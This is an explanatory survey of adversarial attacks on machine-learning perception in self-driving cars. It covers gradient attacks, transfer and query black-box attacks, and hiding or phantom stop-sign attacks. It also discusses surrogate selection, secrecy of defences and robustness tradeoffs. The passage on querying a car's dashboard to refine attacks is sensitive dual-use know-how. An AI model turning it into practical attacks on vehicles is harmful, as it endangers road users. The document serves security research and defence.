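# Adversarial examples and the deployment of machine learning in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems

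## Adversarial examples and how a self-driving car uses predictions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model predict wrongly. The best-known cases are images. For example, a program trained on labelled photographs recognises a panda, but after someone changes the colour of each pixel by an amount too small to see, the program labels the picture as some other animal, often with high confidence. Researchers first described the effect in image-recognising neural networks in 2013, and it persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of pictures that look identical to a person but get different labels from a network.

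Adversarial examples matter in practice because cars now use machine learning models to find lanes, pedestrians and traffic signs. A few stickers on a stop sign might make such a model miss the sign. Whether the car would then drive through the junction depends on everything in the system between the model's prediction and the brakes.

### Why small changes add up

To a model, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Write x for that list, y for the correct label and f for the model. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

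f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to each input value in a test. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The definition only makes sense if a change of that size cannot alter the right answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified very small budgets by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255, so they should not change a classifier's output.

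Why would a model react at all? The simplest case is a linear score. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Adding δ to the input moves the score by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who wants to lower the score pushes an input down by ε wherever its weight is positive and up by ε wherever its weight is negative. Every term then works in the same direction, and the largest possible shift is

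ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, its absolute weights sum to 30.72, and changing every input by ε = 8/255 can shift its score by about 0.96. That is enough to change the classification of any image that scored less than 0.96 in favour of "stop sign", although the average input contributes only about 0.0003 to the shift. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the total shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on the change to each input stays fixed. At the same mean weight, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would allow a shift of about 47.

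Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less. If each input independently goes up or down by ε with equal probability, the expected shift is zero. When every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's.

Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat them as linear for one small step. The gradient shows, for each input value, which direction of change would raise the model's error and how quickly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and used this kind of optimisation to search for the smallest overall change that produced a chosen wrong label. On images of handwritten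 digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the group had trained separately, and attacks against secret models rely on this property.

Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the search for adversarial examples to a single step, called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input value by ε in that direction. For a linear model, this is exactly the worst change possible when no value can move by more than ε. The method also made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. That is a large change, tolerable only because the digits are nearly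 pure black and white.

The method's success popularized the linear argument as a full explanation of adversarial examples, which it probably isn't. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart, and found that the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random ones. The arithmetic above shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't settle why real networks are as fragile as they are.

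### Kinds of attack

A success rate means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

The main distinction in what attackers know is whether they have the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A white-box attacker has them and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has to either prepare the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, or send the target many inputs and use the outputs to refine the attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including knowledge of the training data, and calls the cases in between "gray-box". Studies of driving often apply "white-box" to attackers who know less. For example, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives its white-box attacker the parameters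 of the vision model but no access to the rest of the driving software.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. A digital attack changes the numbers the camera has recorded, as in the formal definition. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) points out that on a real vehicle this requires control of the model's input, for instance by breaking into the internal network and altering images on their way from the camera. An attacker with that much access could arguably do more harm by simpler means. A physical attack changes the scene, with a sticker, a poster or a pattern on the road. The pattern has to keep working after it is printed and when distance, viewing angle and light change, and the budget ε no longer describes it well. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker may change pixels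 by any amount, but only inside a patch on the sign.

Most research on attacking traffic sign recognition pursues one of two goals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines a hiding attack as one that makes a real sign undetectable and an appearing attack as one that makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. An appearing attack has to fool the detector without fooling people nearby, since a real stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how people see such patterns. In that study, 21% of participants took its own artwork-like pattern for a normal sign, while 68% identified a rival pattern containing the word "STOP" as a stop sign, which makes it doubtful that the rival pattern counts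 as an attack.

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of about 99% and a robust accuracy of about 11% against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. A stronger attack at the same budget could only have lowered that 11%, so measuring robust accuracy with one weak attack overstates the model's robustness. Training on adversarial examples can raise robust accuracy but has drawbacks.

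### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

Both accuracies describe a model on its own, but in a car the model is one part of a chain. A single stop sign illustrates how the chain works.

The camera records perhaps 20 frames a second. The width of a sign in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the sign appears half as wide at 40 metres as at 20. The detector, a neural network, takes each frame and returns a list of objects with their positions and labels. A sticker on the sign, if it works, causes an error in this list.

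The tracker then links detections across frames so that a single flicker neither creates nor deletes an object. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe the usual rule, in which the tracker starts a track after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive misses. They took H = 4 and R = 6 from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and R = 40 from a research design. The planner uses the tracked sign to choose a path and speed that bring the car to a stop at the stop line. The controller turns that plan into braking, throttle and steering, and corrects for differences between the planned and actual speed. As the car slows, the next frame changes and the loop runs again. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving software, also includes localisation, which works out where the car is, and prediction, which estimates where other road users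 will go. These two parts matter less for a stop sign.

An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes one model, such as the detector, give wrong outputs. It succeeds at the system level when it makes the whole vehicle, or a driver-assistance function, do the wrong thing. For attacks on stop signs, researchers usually measure component-level success by the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, and system-level success by the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line.

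A detector's average miss rate can be a very poor guide to whether the car stops, because the car must detect the sign while it still has room to brake. At 30 mph, with hard braking of 6 m/s², it needs about 15 metres to stop. If it first detects the sign closer than that, it will overrun the line. If its tracker already holds the sign at 15 metres, it can stop. The frames just before that point therefore matter most. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested an attack that made the detector YOLO v3 miss the sign 53.1% of the time, averaged over all distances. The detector found the altered sign in only 38.2% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in 90.4% between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent from frame to frame, as the simulation assumed, the probability of six misses in a row at that closer range is below one in a million, and any four frames have a two-in-three chance of starting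 a new track. The simulated car stopped, as it did for all five pairings of existing attacks and detectors in the first round of tests, though attacks redesigned around the braking distance were much more effective.

A second weakness of the component-level figures is that they counted attacks as successful even where the detector also missed the unaltered sign. Another attack in the same study had an average success rate of 71.2% against an older detector, YOLO v2. That average covers nine distance bands out to 45 metres, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Those five bands accounted for most of the apparent success.

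Software that remembers detected signs can also make it easier to fake a sign than to hide one. In the production cars that Wang and colleagues examined in 2024, the sign-recognition function commonly kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of success at each moment has about a 35% chance of succeeding overall, while an appearing attack with only a 10% chance at each moment has about a 65% chance.

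Later stages can also overrule a bad prediction. Two of the driving programs that Wong and colleagues attacked in simulation compare the model's predicted path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two diverge too far. But Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) argue in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that perception errors seldom stay confined to perception, and that sensor fusion or trajectory planning can amplify them. Whether later stages correct an error or amplify it depends on the design, and only a test of the whole system can show which will happen.

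Designs have changed since 2022, when Shen and colleagues wrote that industry overwhelmingly built separate modules and kept end-to-end networks for demonstrations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system in the company's driverless taxis: one network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder turns both outputs into predictions and candidate trajectories. Waymo trains these parts jointly, and a separate layer on board the car checks each trajectory. Waymo (2026) describes the same split between fast sensor fusion and slower reasoning. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in similar terms. The chain from detector to controller is therefore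 a simplification. A current car may have no separate sign detector to attack, but it still has to turn pixels into a trajectory, and a wrong internal estimate may or may not lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

### Who is driving when the prediction fails

The consequences of a wrong manoeuvre depend partly on whether a person is there to correct it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the familiar "levels", classifies features by the roles of human and machine. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the human must watch the road throughout. A chart from SAE (2022) states that the user of such features is still driving ("you are driving"), even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them to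 do so. Levels 4 and 5 need no human fallback, though Level 4 works only under set conditions, such as within one city, while Level 5 works anywhere. The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels.

The driver of a Level 2 car is a fairly good fallback against a hiding attack, because the altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign to a person. In many cars, sign recognition mainly shows the driver an icon, so an attack that succeeds at the system level may only keep that icon from appearing. A phantom sign that triggers sudden braking leaves the driver much less time to react. Marchiori and colleagues count human takeover as available at Level 3 too, but there the system normally has to request it, and nothing prompts a request if the detector misses a sign without any indication of a problem. At Level 4, the software and the other sensors have to catch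 the error without relying on a driver.

### Attacks and ordinary hard inputs

Cars also misread the road when nobody has attacked them. Snow may cover a sign, the sun may shine straight into the lens, or a sign's red paint may have faded. These inputs may be rare and dangerous, but nobody chose them to cause an error. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA was concerned that glare and airborne matter degraded the camera images, and that the system failed to detect this or warned the driver too late.

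The distinction affects how developers estimate the risk. A developer can find out how often low sun occurs on a route, record a few thousand examples and measure the error rate. But the frequency of attacks depends on what people decide to do, and an attacker can search for inputs that the test drives missed. Doing well on one problem also doesn't guarantee much about the other. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, networks could still classify handwritten digits under heavy random noise but failed when the digits were altered by tiny, deliberately chosen changes.

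An adversarial example must also cause an error that a human wouldn't make. If someone takes down a stop sign to make a self-driving car drive through a junction without stopping, that isn't an adversarial example, because a human driver new to the junction would make the same error.

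## Experiments on attacking a model that is kept secret

Car makers don't publish the parameters of their perception models, but security advice for developers is still to plan for black-box attacks, which don't require those parameters. Experiments since 2016 have measured how well the two kinds of black-box attack work. Transfer attacks are prepared on another model, called the surrogate, while query attacks are refined using the target model's outputs.

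### Attacking a copy

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains a surrogate model for the same task as the target, runs a white-box attack on it, and feeds the resulting inputs to the target. This can work because separately trained models tend to make mistakes on the same altered inputs. One theory attributes this tendency to faint but predictive patterns that models learn and people overlook. The surrogate may be a published model. If no suitable one exists, the attacker can train one, but that normally requires tens of thousands of labelled examples.

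In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate on data labeled by the target. For handwritten digits, the attacker starts with about 100 images, has the target label each one, and trains a first, poor surrogate. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a small step (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that changes the surrogate's score for that image's label. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. When the researchers added random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. The attacker learns more about where the target switches from one label to another by changing images in the directions to which the surrogate is sensitive.

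The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers online. The service took 36 hours to produce a model that was 94.97% accurate on unaltered digits, and it returned only labels. The surrogate was only 81.20% accurate, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the hosted model. The researchers also trained a surrogate starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time, so an attacker evidently doesn't need an accurate surrogate.

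The copy does not have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) trained neural-network surrogates to imitate five types of classifier. With the best training variant, the surrogates gave the same label as the target on 84% to 89% of test digits for four of the types, and on 61% for decision trees. The paper also used logistic regression, a simple linear method, as the surrogate in attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Generating new images from only a random subset of the existing ones in later rounds cut the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, but the surrogate matched the target less closely.

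These success rates are high partly because the tests were easy. The budget was ε = 0.3, which suits only black-and-white digits and is nearly ten times the 8/255 that is common for colour photographs. The researchers had also uploaded the training data themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these experiments trained models on each customer's own data, whereas Google had already trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. Papernot and colleagues also tried traffic signs, but on a model they had trained locally to distinguish 43 types. Between 64% and 69% of the altered signs fooled it. The budget was again ε = 0.3, but it is hard to compare because the pixel values had been rescaled.

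Ready-made services were harder to study. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested four commercial platforms on object recognition and gender classification, using 180 combinations of attack components and 200 starting images for each task. Only some conclusions from laboratory models held for the platforms. Measuring success required new metrics, because a platform may return several labels at once, and its labels may not match those in the researchers' dataset. The early experiments show that secrecy alone doesn't stop an attack, but their success rates of 84% and 96% don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular commercial system.

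### Learning from the answers

Query attacks don't require a copy of the secret model. Suppose an online service reports how confident it is that a photo shows a dog, and an attacker wants it to label a photo of a cat as a dog. The attacker raises one colour value in the cat photo slightly, submits the photo again and uses the change in the "dog" confidence to estimate one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so estimating the full gradient this way would take over 150,000 queries for a single step of the attack.

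Practical attacks try to use few queries. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, sample a few colour values at a time and blur the estimates, so that each query also gives information about neighbouring pixels. They use a local surrogate model only to find the parts of the picture that matter. The attack keeps a change if it raises the target's confidence in the wrong label, and stops once that confidence passes 0.5. If the target returns only a label, without confidence scores, this method can't be used, and attacks in general become less efficient because most small changes don't alter the output. An attacker can also develop the attack mostly on a surrogate and query the target only at the end. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, needed two queries per image against commercial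 services, and warned that keeping a model in the cloud can give a false sense of security.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, can weaken the effect of the resulting images. Panebianco and colleagues compressed 150 adversarial images from each of four attacks and counted an image as surviving if the model's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05. By that strict test, 18.67% of the images from their own attack survived, 15.33% from an attack that changes large squares, and 2% or less from each of the other two. Long runs of nearly identical queries can also alert the provider, who may slow or block the account.

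### A proof that the attack succeeds

Both routes can fail on a given image. *Contract And Conquer*, by Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), combines them and adds a mathematical guarantee. The attacker picks an image x and trains a surrogate on the target's outputs for x and about 300 similar images. The attacker then uses a white-box attack to find an adversarial example for the surrogate and tries it on the target. If the example fails, the attacker adds it to the surrogate's training data, along with the target's output, and tries again in a slightly smaller region around the failed example.

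The proof rests on how close successive attempts get. Let ε be the budget, and let t be the factor by which the region shrinks in each round, 0.99 in the experiments. The attempts in rounds n − 1 and n then lie at most ε × tⁿ⁻¹ apart. Suppose that on every image the target has labelled, the surrogate gives the same label, with a score more than 2m above the runner-up's. Suppose also that its scores change by at most g times the size of a change in the input. Once

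ε × tⁿ⁻¹ < m / g,

no score can differ by m or more between the two attempts, so the surrogate must give both the same label. It gives the newer attempt a wrong label, because that attempt fools it. It therefore gives the older attempt the same wrong label. But the surrogate has learned to agree with the target on the older attempt, so the target must have got it wrong too.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the white-box attack fools the retrained surrogate in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within the budget, the surrogate learns the correct label at each failed attempt, until the region around the latest attempt is too small to contain anything that fools the surrogate. The assumption then fails, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore implies that an attacker who can keep fooling such a surrogate will also fool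 the target, but not that every secret model has adversarial examples.

The number of rounds can also be large. With ε = 0.125, t = 0.99, m = 0.1 and g = 10, the inequality holds only after about 250 rounds. The experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allowed 500 queries per image, and building the first surrogate used about 300 of them. With those values of m and g, the guarantee would come too late. In practice, the attack fooled the target on all 100 test images in each experiment, well before any such limit, so it performed better than the theorem alone would suggest. However, the changes to the images were large. On ImageNet, the biggest change to any colour value averaged 0.12 to 0.17, or roughly 30 to 43 of the 255 steps. GeoDA, an existing attack that also sees only labels, needed 0.18 to 0.19.

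### Matching the surrogate to the target

Most experiments on transfer use undefended models as surrogates, but the target's developers may have used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, or some other defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether the surrogate should have a defence as well. They ran nine attacks across 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. The models classified images from either ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The budgets were 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

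The table gives the percentage of images that the targets got wrong, averaged over the nine attacks. For each task, the defended surrogate is the available defended model with median robustness.

| Target models | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
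| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

Attackers did better in every row when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. However, two of the weakest attacks did better on defended ImageNet models with an undefended surrogate.

This result matters to developers who rely on published success rates, because earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates and so made defended targets look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points to the defended models' error rate, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet the factor was 2.15. Defending the target still made far more difference than the choice of surrogate. Defended CIFAR-10 models classified about 70% of images correctly under the strongest attack, even with the better surrogate,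 while undefended models classified less than 2% correctly under the strongest attack on them. The attacker had no access to the parameters in either case, so secrecy gave the undefended CIFAR-10 models almost no protection in these experiments.

The surrogates in these tests had a large advantage because they had learned the same classes from the same public datasets as the targets. Fenaux and colleagues consider this realistic, since training data often come from public sources. Attackers don't have this advantage against a car maker that trains on its own recordings.

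### Whether robust models make better surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded, more worryingly, that adversarial training makes a model a better tool for attacking almost any other model. From 36 network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, they selected eight surrogates and sixteen larger targets. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, adversarially trained targets averaged 48% accuracy against attacks from standard surrogates, but 13% against attacks from adversarially trained ones. Standard targets also did worse against adversarially trained surrogates, with 27% accuracy compared with 33% against standard ones.

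Fenaux and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. Much of this conflict arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Fenaux and colleagues compared defended models with one another, from barely robust to very robust, while Awad and colleagues compared adversarially trained models with standard ones. Having a defence may therefore affect transfer even if the defence's strength does not. The evidence that strength doesn't matter is also weak, because the correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack, and ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

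Both studies found that a defended surrogate works better against defended targets, but their results differ for undefended targets. In the table above, the undefended surrogate does far more damage to undefended ImageNet models, whereas Awad and colleagues found a small advantage for the adversarially trained surrogate.

The most likely reason is that Awad and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16/255, four times the budget Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that changes this large can spoil the content of a picture for any model, so a successful attack no longer shows that the models share a weakness. In their tests at 16/255, a basic attack fooled standard models 78.5% of the time when it came from a robust surrogate and 6.2% when it came from a standard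 one. At 4/255, attacks from a robust surrogate fooled a standard model of the same design only 5.6% of the time. These results fit the explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the budget, because the robust surrogates at the two budgets had different designs.

Two other differences may contribute. Awad and colleagues used a single attack, designed to transfer between different kinds of network, and their adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255, which gives fairly mild robustness. Their results also varied strongly with network design, which the averages don't show. When the surrogate was a smaller network from the same family as the target, the standard version could be the better choice. Attacks from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. An attacker who knows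 which family of networks a car uses may therefore prefer a different surrogate from an attacker who has to guess.

Awad and colleagues also suggest why defended models are vulnerable to attacks built on each other. Their adversarially trained networks relied more on the parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, and less on the texture of its feathers. If all defended networks depend on the same parts, a change that disrupts those parts will disrupt many of the networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found similar overlap when they mapped the pixels each model was sensitive to. They conclude that a public defence can expose private ones of the same kind, because attackers can practise on it. A developer who uses a published training method gains robustness but also helps attackers choose a surrogate.

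### Hiding whether a model has a defence

If attacks work better when the attacker's surrogate matches the target, a developer might gain by keeping secret whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate and the developer chooses a defended or undefended target. In the secret version both choose at the same time, while in the transparent version the developer chooses first and the attacker sees the choice.

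Their ImageNet results for one strong attack, VNI-FGSM, show where a gain can come from. These are the target's error rates:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who has to reveal the choice of model should deploy the defended one. The attacker will then use a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. A developer who can hide the choice does slightly better by deploying the undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. Both surrogates then give the attacker the same expected error rate, 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the rate by 0.34 percentage points. Revealing the choice raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two datasets, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best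 of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. This holds in their model, but the effect is tiny and the set-up favours it. The transparent developer has to commit to one option and cannot randomise, so transparency can never do better than secrecy in this game. The gain from secrecy in their example also depends on the undefended model making fewer errors on unaltered images (24.22%, compared with 28.34% for the defended model). If the game counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and hiding the choice would gain nothing.

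The usual objection to relying on secrecy goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a good thing to keep secret because it is short, random and easy to replace. But every car with the same driving software carries a copy of the model's parameters, and replacing them means retraining and retesting the model. Attackers can also approximate the parameters with a surrogate model, without any leak, whereas a partly correct guess at a well-designed key is useless.

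The game is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. In a zero-sum game, a developer can announce the mixing policy ("undefended 21.53% of the time") and lose nothing, provided that each random draw, which serves as the key, stays secret. Fenaux and colleagues accept that secrecy isn't enough on its own, and suggest that mixing several defences might bring larger gains if attacks on one don't transfer to the others.

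That condition may be hard to meet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, programs that try to remove adversarial changes from an image before a classifier sees it. They ranged from simple blurring to generative models that partly redraw the picture. An attack prepared on a ninth purifier fooled the classifier behind each of the eight between 58% and 96% of the time at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so switching at random among the eight would have done little to stop it. The attacker had access to the classifier and didn't know only the purifier, so these figures don't apply to a system that is entirely secret.

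### Testing with surrogates before release

Developers can run the same attacks on their own models first. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way to choose the surrogates. They consider complete testing infeasible because nobody can try every attack from every model an attacker might use. They recommend more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one that resembles the model under test and one that doesn't. A similar surrogate probably shares more weaknesses with the target, while a dissimilar one may reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

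Cox and Bunzel measure the resemblance between networks by centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The tester feeds the same images to two networks and records their internal activations. For each network, the tester finds which pairs of images produce similar activations, and CKA measures how closely the two patterns agree, from 0 to 1. Cox and Bunzel suggest a minimum of about 0.55 for a "similar" surrogate and a maximum of 0.35 for a "dissimilar" one. Most pairs of convolutional networks, the classic design for images, score between 0.32 and 0.57. The tester then runs attacks from each surrogate and uses regression to estimate the risk from untested surrogates.

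The proposal is sensible but untested, since Cox and Bunzel report no experiment of their own. The results on matching also suggest that testers should include both defended and undefended surrogates at each level of similarity, which makes at least four. A tester who chose surrogates by CKA alone might pick only undefended ones. For a defended CIFAR-10 model, that would have meant reporting 4.61 points of added error when an attacker could achieve 17.19. Similar architecture isn't a reliable guide either, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 barely transferred between a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The most successful surrogate gives only a lower bound on the risk, because an attacker may have a better one.

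### What secrecy is worth for a car

Fenaux and colleagues set query attacks aside because a provider can mostly counter them by limiting the number of queries. That works for an online service, whose operator sees every request. But anyone who buys or rents a car can hold signs in front of its camera for as long as they like, and no request passes through the maker's servers. If the dashboard shows the speed limit or stop sign that the car has recognised, the attacker gets a label for each query. At ten seconds per sign, the 800 queries that sufficed against Amazon's digit classifier would take a little over two hours, and 6,400 would take about 18.

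The attack would still be harder than on a web service. The dashboard shows no confidence scores, and camera noise could hide the tiny differences that gradient estimates depend on. JPEG compression stopped many adversarial images from working, which suggests that fine patterns would not survive printing, the lens and the car's image processing unless the attacker planned for it. Some cars may display a sign only if they are moving or if the sign matches the map. An owner who can get into the car's computer may find it easier to copy the software and extract the model's parameters, which would make the attack white-box.

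Driverless taxis are better protected against attacks that rely on queries. A passenger sees only how the car drives, not what it has detected. Each trial takes place on a public road, and the operator can review the vehicle's recordings. Limits on queries are more realistic for these vehicles, but they don't prevent a transfer attack, which may need no queries.

The main obstacle to a transfer attack on a car is finding a good surrogate model. The attacker has neither the maker's recordings nor its list of classes, and the car may combine the model with maps, tracking and other sensors. These differences probably help explain why transfer attacks on production cars had a success rate of only 6.67% in tests, far below the laboratory figures. The low average is somewhat reassuring for makers, but it doesn't protect a particular model if someone has found a good surrogate for it.

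Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without access to the model's parameters, which allows a rough estimate of how much protection secret parameters give on their own. At a budget of 4/255, the strongest of seven transfer attacks fooled the standard model it was prepared on 96.4% of the time, but three other standard models only 14.3% of the time. At 16/255, it fooled the other models 71.9% of the time, and 95.5% with a better surrogate. Against four robust models at 4/255, a basic attack succeeded on average 30% of the time with access to the parameters and 5.8% without.

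Secrecy helps most when the attacker can make only small changes to the image. A sticker on a stop sign is not limited to small changes, so the low success rates at a perturbation limit of 4/255 are a poor guide to how well attacks would work on the road.

Keeping the parameters secret has little downside for a car maker and makes attacks more laborious, so Kerckhoffs's principle alone is not a good reason to publish them. But a safety case that relies on secrecy can fail without warning, because anyone who extracts the model from one car can mount a white-box attack on every car with the same software. The maker may not find out about the leak until someone attacks. A developer who measures robust accuracy with full access to the model gets a figure that would still hold after such a leak.

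## Mathematical arguments that robustness can cost accuracy

A developer who doesn't want to rely on secrecy has to make the model itself robust, usually by adversarial training. Models trained this way tend to classify fewer unaltered images correctly. Theorists disagree about whether this drop in accuracy is unavoidable or comes from current training methods.

### A problem with no accurate and robust solution

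Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each of which follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the others.

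With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore about 99.9% accurate, and training for accuracy alone will favour it.

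Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a change to the input), then its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

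δp / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap on robust accuracy is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The proof works because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature points to the true label and the weak ones point away from it. Unaltered inputs show the same disagreement in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. To misclassify at most 1% of unaltered inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements, so it classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly (a fifth of 95%).

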